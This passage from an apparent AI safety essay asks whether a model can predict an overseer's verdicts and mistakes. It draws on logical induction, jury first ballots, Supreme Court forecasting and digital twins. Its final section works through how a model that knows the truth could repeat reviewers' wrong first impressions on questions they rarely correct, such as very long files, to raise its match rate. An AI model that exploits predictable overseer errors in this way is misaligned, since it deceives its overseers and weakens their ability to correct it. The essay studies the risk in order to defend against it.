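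Garrabrant and colleagues define good reasoning through a market. A share in a statement pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability that the statement is true. A reasoner is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a polynomial-time program could generate can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount. They construct an algorithm that meets this condition and prove many consequences, two of which bear directly on predicting an overseer.

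The first, provability induction, applies to any list of statements, one for each day, that a fast program can write down. If all the statements are provable, the probability that the reasoner gives to the *n*th statement on day *n* approaches 1 as *n* grows, however long the proofs are. If they are all disprovable, it approaches 0.

For example, suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although no general proof of this exists, and that running it on the number *n* takes 2ⁿ days. The reasoner eventually becomes almost certain, by day *n*, that the *n*th output will be 0, 1 or 2. If this has happened by day 40, the reasoner reaches its conclusion about the 40th output roughly a trillion days before the run finishes. The proof uses a hypothetical trader who buys a share whenever the price is noticeably below a dollar, waits for the run to finish and collects the dollar. If the reasoner kept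 underpricing such statements forever, the trader's profits would have no limit, which the definition rules out.

The second theorem covers outputs with no usable pattern. Suppose that each statement on the list can be proved or disproved, that a share *p* of them are true in the long run, and that no fast method, even one that uses the reasoner's own past probabilities, can pick out an infinite part of the list with a different share of true statements. Then the reasoner's probability for the *n*th statement on day *n* approaches *p*. If extremely distant digits of π are as hard to predict as they seem, the reasoner will assign a probability of about 10% to each claim that such a digit is a 7.

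Let the *n*th statement be "the overseer will judge question *n* wrongly". If the overseer always misjudges some easily recognised kind of question, the first theorem implies that the reasoner will learn to predict those errors, even if each verdict takes centuries to compute. If no fast method can distinguish the errors from random ones, the reasoner can do no better than predict the overall error rate, as with a student facing an overseer who has a secret key. Long deliberation therefore doesn't by itself protect an overseer against this kind of predictor.

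The theorems describe what happens eventually and set no useful limit on how long the learning takes. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical and inefficient in its use of resources. A real model may therefore never find a pattern that the ideal reasoner would. The model also needs evidence about how past computations turned out, which an overseer supplies whenever it trains the model on its verdicts.

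### What could be compressed

Repeated patterns made chess search easier to compress. In a related network that predicts human moves, Monroe and colleagues found parts that responded to familiar tactics such as forks, where one piece attacks two others. The poor results at Fischer random chess show how much worse a network can play when the patterns change.

It also helped that several moves are often almost equally good, so a network can disagree with the search and lose very little. In the trial with different thinking times, a network that matched Stockfish's preferred move only 62% of the time still solved 84% of its puzzles. The networks also had unusually detailed feedback, since Stockfish scored every legal move. Few human overseers could give that much information about each question.

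Search remained most useful where one precise line decided the result, as in a five-move checkmate. Ladders in Go are similar, since these capturing sequences can run across the whole board and a single distant stone can change how they end. Human beginners learn them early, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in its training. An overseer's verdict might resist compression in the same way if it depended on every step of a long proof. An honest model would then also have to get every step right.

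Game search fails tests 1 to 3 because networks predict its choices far better than chance on typical positions. It doesn't pass test 4 because the positions that remain hard are those where the best move is hard to find, which doesn't make the search's own mistakes hard to predict. It passes only the part of test 5 about whether the overseer has the resources to run the process.

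## Human deliberation predicted from outside

Game-playing networks learned to skip most of a search, but human deliberation is less regular than a chess engine's search, and a single careful verdict may take hours. A model could still predict the outcome of a week of argument between reviewers without simulating it, if people usually reach the verdict suggested by their first impressions or known leanings.

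### Fifteen seconds against four minutes

Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) tried to build such a shortcut in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*. They wanted one because an AI that made thousands of careful human judgements a second might be very capable while remaining understandable to people. Careful judgements are slow to collect, so they hoped a model could learn mostly from quick ones.

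In the Fermi task, people judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, without looking anything up. One question was whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms. Another was whether the population of Moscow, multiplied by the angle between a clock's hands at 1:45, is less than 15 million. In the Politifact task, people judged whether a politician's statement was true, and they could search the web. In both tasks, they answered with a probability and then had two more periods to change it.

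| Task | Fast | Medium | Slow | Judgements | People | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi | 15 seconds | 60 more | 180 more | 18,577 | 619 | 2,379 |
| Politifact | 30 seconds | 90 more | 360 more | 7,974 | 594 | 1,769 |

Evans and colleagues then tried to predict slow judgements that they had kept out of the training data. Several of their methods were forms of collaborative filtering, which online shops use to guess a customer's rating of a product from the ratings of similar customers. Another was a Bayesian regression that pooled everyone's judgements on a question, regardless of who made them. They scored each method by the average squared difference between its predictions and people's actual slow judgements, then repeated the test with only about 3% of the slow judgements left in the training data.

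| Method | Fermi | Fermi, 3% of slow judgements | Politifact | Politifact, 3% of slow judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Best standard collaborative filtering | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Bayesian regression | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Average judgement, given the true answer | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
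| True answer with full confidence | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |

The best method reduced the error by 29% on Fermi questions and 10% on political statements, compared with always predicting 50%. On Fermi questions, about two thirds of that gain remained when nearly all the training data came from faster judgements. So faster judgements could replace many of the slow ones, but the predictions weren't very good with either kind.

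The last two rows use the true answer, which the other methods didn't have. Predicting the true answer with full confidence did badly because people hedge. If someone gives a true statement a probability of 0.7, a prediction of 1 has a squared error of 0.09, while a prediction of 0.5 has an error of 0.04. Using the truth to choose between two average judgements worked much better, and on political statements it beat every other method.

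On Fermi questions the regression did even better, so how people had answered a question was more informative than the correct answer. This must be partly because some questions are easier than others, which affects people's confidence. But some questions also misled people so consistently that their average error was larger than if they had all said 50%. Unlike the correct answer alone, pooled answers can predict these shared mistakes.

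Evans and colleagues gave several reasons for the modest results. Extra time improved participants' accuracy less than the researchers had expected. Half of the participants answered five questions or fewer, so it was hard to distinguish differences in skill from noise, and the best two thirds may all have been equally skilled. There were also too few questions for the language models of 2018 to learn which kinds people find difficult, so the methods relied on other people having already answered the same question. They concluded that their data was unlikely to be a good test of whether machines can predict slow judgements.

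### A jury's first vote

Juries allow a stronger test of group deliberation, because jurors start with separate opinions and must usually agree on a verdict. In the 1950s Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel interviewed jurors from 225 trials and reconstructed how each jury had split on its first ballot. The majority on that ballot nearly always prevailed, and the minority reversed it in only about one case in ten. They concluded that deliberation hardly matters, because the outcome is usually decided before it begins.

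Later data supports the pattern more than the conclusion. *A Jury of One* (Waters and Hans, 2009) used a survey of nearly 3,500 jurors in felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington. When a substantial majority, such as eight of twelve jurors, favoured conviction on the first ballot, 89% of juries convicted. When a majority of that size favoured acquittal, 87% acquitted. By comparison, always guessing "guilty" would have been right about two thirds of the time in Kalven and Zeisel's trials.

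In *The Hung Jury*, Hans, Hannaford-Agor and colleagues counted the outright reversals in the same survey. Of 89 juries with a strong majority for conviction on the first vote, 11 acquitted, and of 71 with a strong majority for acquittal, three convicted. The difference could be due to chance, but it fits mock-jury experiments in which a minority persuaded others to acquit more easily than to convict.

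The first ballot usually comes after deliberation has begun. Only about two in ten jurors said their jury took it right at the start, while four in ten said it came early in the discussion and the rest said it came in the middle or later. In juries that talked first, jurors had already influenced one another before they voted. Waters and Hans found that 62% of jurors changed their minds at least once during the trial, and 24% did so during deliberation.

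A first ballot also predicts little when the jury splits evenly or nearly so. In the survey, 80% of such juries still reached a verdict, but the vote didn't indicate which one. Five of Kalven and Zeisel's ten evenly split juries convicted, as did 71% of the 24 in a later study. Juries hung more often after a close first vote and when jurors found the evidence ambiguous. Kalven and Zeisel thought one or two jurors seldom hold out to the end unless other jurors agreed with them at the beginning.

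Pressure to agree may make a group easier to predict than its members. Waters and Hans asked jurors what verdict they would have given alone, and in 38% of juries at least one juror disagreed with the jury's decision. Of the 351 jurors who disagreed, 269 had gone along with the majority and 82 had held out. Someone predicting the verdict could ignore most of their private opinions. A first ballot is a coarse-grained description, like the block labels that Israeli and Goldenfeld gave to cellular automata, and it works as a predictor because the jury's own procedure discards much of the detail that the ballot leaves out.

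Observers can begin predicting a verdict even before a court chooses the jurors. *Measuring Fairness* (Edwards, 2026) estimates the chance of a guilty verdict from the preferences of people in the jury pool. Suppose 75% of the pool would convict, and the court draws twelve jurors at random. About 84% of juries would then start with at least eight votes for conviction, and fewer than 1% with at least eight for acquittal. Since first majorities tend to prevail, a survey of the pool would predict most verdicts.

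### Forecasting the Supreme Court

The justices of the US Supreme Court consider each case for months and leave long records of how they voted. In *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court*, Katz, Bommarito and Blackman (2016) trained a model that combines the predictions of many decision trees. To forecast each term from 1816 to the one that began in 2014, they trained it only on earlier terms. Its inputs included the legal issue, the court that had previously heard the case, and how often each justice had voted to reverse such courts. The model was more accurate than always choosing the most common outcome of the previous ten terms, but by less than three percentage points for case outcomes. Its lead over simple rules shrank after John Roberts became chief justice in 2005.

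Stiglitz (2026), in *The Predictable Court*, fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter language model on information from the lower courts' decisions, the written arguments and the oral argument transcripts. He trained it on the 2010 to 2023 terms and tested it on the 2024 term. He also reran older methods on the 2024 term.

| Predictor | Period | Votes correct | Cases correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues | 1816–2015 | 71.9% | 70.2% |
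| Commonest outcome of the past ten terms | 1816–2015 | 66.2% | 67.5% |
| Stiglitz | 2024 term | 74% | 82% |
| Katz and colleagues' method, rerun | 2024 term | 68% | 75% |
| Decision trees first used in 2002, rerun | 2024 term | 68% | 72% |
| Always "reverse" | 2024 term | 65% | 73% |
| Crowd of human forecasters | 2024 term | 81% | 76% |

The older methods barely beat "always reverse" on the 2024 term, if at all. The decision trees from 2002 had correctly predicted 75% of the cases in an earlier term, compared with 59% for legal experts. On the 2024 term, a slightly simplified version of the trees predicted fewer cases correctly than "always reverse" did. Stiglitz's model beat that rule by five cases out of 56.

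One term is too little evidence to show that a model forecasts better than people. The human forecasts came from FantasySCOTUS, an online contest. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Congratulations To Kirill Muzyka, Chief Justice of FantasySCOTUS for OT 2024* (2025), the crowd's accuracy on cases fell from 83.05% to 76.36% between one term and the next. That drop is larger than the margin by which Stiglitz's model beat the crowd. The crowd could also wait until just before each decision and use later commentary, whereas the model had to forecast right after oral argument.

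The model predicted reversals much better than affirmances, a difference its average doesn't show. Its published scores imply that it correctly predicted 39 of the 41 reversals but only seven of the 15 affirmances, including one of the six unanimous ones. The Court tends to take cases that the justices suspect the lower court got wrong, so an affirmance may mean that a full hearing changed their minds, although the Court also takes cases for other reasons. The model seems to have defaulted to predicting a reversal when it had little evidence either way.

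It succeeded largely when justices voted with their usual allies. It correctly predicted 89% of the cases that ended 6–3, many of which split the justices along ideological lines, but only 60% of those that ended 7–2. In *Thompson v. United States*, it predicted that Justices Alito and Thomas would uphold a conviction for making false statements. They voted to reverse, because the law covered false statements but not ones that were merely misleading. Stiglitz suggests that their commitment to the exact text outweighed their usual scepticism towards criminal defendants.

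General-purpose language models have a similar weakness. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the 2025 term. Much of the models' accuracy on individual votes reflected the justices' usual ideological alignment. They also predicted too many ideological splits, especially in politically charged cases that the Court settled on narrow technical grounds.

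People who watch the hearings can make the opposite mistake of trusting a signal from the particular case too much. *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?* (Feldman, 2026) describes *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about police access to phone location records. After oral argument, the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to allow the warrants. The justices later ruled 6–3 that the government had carried out a search, which one observer found somewhat surprising.

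In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether a judge's philosophy alone is enough to predict a decision. They gave ten language models a profile of each justice's past opinions on fourteen points, such as natural law versus legal positivism, but withheld the justices' names. Each of the 110 test cases had one opinion for the Court and one dissent that reached the opposite answer, so a model that ignored the profile would be right exactly half the time.

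| | Opinions of the Court | Dissents | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a profile | 91% | 9% | 50% |
| With a profile | 83% | 41% | 62% |

The profile helped the models detect when a justice might disagree with the Court, but they still did worse on dissents than a coin toss would. The high figure for the Court's opinions may also be partly due to memorization, because the Court had published all these decisions by June 2025.

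### Digital twins and the people they copy

Researchers also use language models to imitate particular people. They give a model a long record of someone's answers to create a "digital twin", then ask it what that person would say to a new question. Since people don't always give the same answer twice, researchers usually compare a twin's accuracy with the person's own consistency. As *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) explains, they ask the person the same questions again two weeks later and divide the twin's accuracy by the share of answers that stayed the same.

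*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) summarises two of the main results. Joon Sung Park and colleagues built digital twins of people from interviews and surveys. The twins predicted people's answers to the General Social Survey 86% as accurately as people reproduced their own answers. Twins built from Twin-2K-500, a dataset of more than 500 answers from each of 2,058 Americans, were 71.7% accurate, or 87.7% as accurate as people reproducing their own answers. Those twins reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects the researchers tested.

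The Twin-2K-500 figures imply that people matched their own earlier answers about 82% of the time. Dividing by this number makes the twins look better than they are. Suppose every question has a yes-or-no answer, and a person gives their usual answer 90% of the time and the other one at random. Two answers to the same question then agree with probability

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

A perfect predictor would always name the usual answer and be right 90% of the time, or 110% of the person's consistency. A coin toss would reach 61% of that consistency. On this simplified scale, a twin with 71.7% accuracy is just over halfway from guessing to the best possible result. Real surveys include questions with more than two answers, so the twin's exact position would differ.

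Random variation in a reviewer's answers, like randomly reversed verdicts, would do an overseer little harm. The danger comes from cases where the reviewer's usual answer is wrong, and a good twin would learn those answers.

Much of some digital twins' accuracy comes from predicting what people say in general. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could infer people's personality scores from their writing. Many predictions stayed close to what the model would predict for anyone, which keeps the average error low because most people are near the average. GPT-4 provided the most convincing, but still limited, evidence of predicting individuals. In one study in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), people averaged 3.579 on one scale and their twins 3.573, but across the study's scales the twins varied less than the people did.

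*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) uses two measures that help separate these abilities. The first compares different people's answers to the same question, and the second compares one person's answers across many questions. A model that predicted the same typical answers for everyone could do well on the second measure, because most people agree with some statements more than others, but its predictions would not show how people differ.

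These criticisms damage market research more than they reassure an overseer. If a large group of reviewers supplies the training verdicts, a model can match most of those verdicts by predicting a typical reviewer, without an accurate copy of each one. But people answer most survey questions in seconds, so even a perfect twin of this kind might not predict what someone would conclude after weeks of argument.

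### Reusing old conclusions

Psychologists suggest that shortcuts to human judgement may exist because people meet many similar questions and could save effort by reusing parts of earlier answers, which would be a human form of amortization. Ishita Dasgupta, Samuel Gershman and colleagues tested this in *Remembrance of inferences past* (2018) by asking people how likely a scene was to contain certain objects, given that it contained another.

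People answering such a question tend to judge a group of objects more likely when the question lists typical examples, and less likely when it lists odd ones. In three experiments, the wording of one question also influenced answers to the next, but only when the two were related. A further test, in which people did something else at the same time, suggested that they had kept a summary of their first answer rather than every possibility they had considered.

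In *A theory of learning to infer* (2020), Dasgupta, Gershman and colleagues proposed that people learn a fast way of answering questions that works best on the kinds they meet most often. This could explain why people sometimes give too little weight to new evidence and sometimes too little to what they already knew. The researchers could produce either error by changing the mix of questions. If reviewers work this way, a model with information about which cases they usually handle could predict the direction of their mistakes on unusual ones.

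A more general argument starts from the tractable cognition thesis, which holds that people can compute only what is feasible with limited time and memory. Many researchers take "feasible" to mean that a problem is in P. In *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008), Iris van Rooij argued for a looser standard that also admits methods that become extremely slow only when a particular feature of the problem is large. For example, a method might take 2ᵏ × *n* steps for *n* facts, of which *k* all affect one another. With a thousand facts, it takes about a million steps if *k* is 10 and about 10¹⁵ if *k* is 40.

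If the thesis is right, human verdicts can't be as hard to compute as the hardest problems in PSPACE, and a large enough computer could simulate the person who gives them. We still wouldn't know whether the verdicts could be predicted with less computation than the simulation takes.

### When thinking adds something new

People sometimes discover something new while deliberating. A mathematician might believe a proof for a week and then think of a counterexample. Someone predicting the verdict from the mathematician's past opinions would get it wrong unless they found the counterexample too. Reviewers can also gather information that isn't contained in the question, for instance by running a program or telephoning a witness. If they use a powerful tool, such as a long simulation, predicting their verdict may require the tool's output.

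Reviewers may also change how they deliberate. Stiglitz warns that a new justice or a shift in politics could make patterns from earlier terms less useful. Similarly, if an oversight panel regularly changed its members and methods, an old predictor would be less accurate until it was retrained on the panel's new verdicts.

New discoveries give less protection when the model already has the information to be discovered, such as the existence of the counterexample or what the program will do. It then only has to predict whether the reviewer will find out. This sometimes depends on luck, such as which file the reviewer opens first, and sometimes on habit. For example, a reviewer who never tests a program with an empty file will keep missing the faults that only an empty file reveals.

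### When the first impression is wrong

High average accuracy can hide failure on exactly the questions that need deliberation. Suppose reviewers judge 1,000 questions, and deliberation reverses their first impression on 100 of them. A predictor might have this record:

| What deliberation did | Questions | Verdicts predicted correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the first impression | 900 | 850 | 94.4% |
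| Reversed it | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All questions | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

On the questions where deliberation changed the result, this predictor is right no more often than a coin toss. Someone who always repeated the first impression would also be right 90% of the time overall, but wrong on every reversed question. The predictor in the table still has some skill, because 50 of the 100 reversals it predicts actually happen, whereas picking 100 questions at random would find only about ten.

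If all 100 reversals correct a wrong first impression, and the reviewers fail to correct another 20, a model that reports the truth matches 980 verdicts, compared with the predictor's 900. Saving a few thousand steps wouldn't make up for the difference at the step penalty used earlier, so training would favour honesty over this shortcut.

A model that knows the truth and can also guess first impressions can match more verdicts. It can tell that the first impression is wrong on 120 questions. The reviewers correct five out of six of these, so telling the truth is still the best policy unless the model can recognise a group of questions on which they usually fail. If 24 of the 120 involve very long files, and the reviewers correct only eight of those, the model can repeat the first impression on these 24 and tell the truth on all the others. It then disagrees with 12 verdicts instead of 20,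 and its match rate rises from 98% to 98.8%.

The overseer's safety in this example depends on those 120 questions. A predictor could be right about 90% of all verdicts without identifying which wrong first impressions will survive, and honesty would then remain the best policy. A predictor with lower overall accuracy might still have identified the long files.

Jury records can't show how often this happens with real reviewers, because nobody knows for certain which verdicts were wrong. Evans and colleagues' method suits the question better because they collected fast and slow judgements about matters with known answers. They found that people seldom changed a confident fast judgement, while judgements near 50% often moved towards one side. If people also seldom change confident judgements that are mistaken, a model could learn to identify the errors reviewers are least likely to correct.

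Jury verdicts and Supreme Court decisions fail tests 1 and 3, because first ballots and ideological alignments predict typical outcomes better than the base rate does. On test 2, there is no evidence that human deliberation resists a predictor with a large stored table. Nobody has shown that human deliberation passes test 4, and the evidence that people reuse old conclusions suggests that a predictor could learn at least some of their mistakes. It passes the resource part of test 5 only while there are few enough verdicts for people to deliberate on each one.
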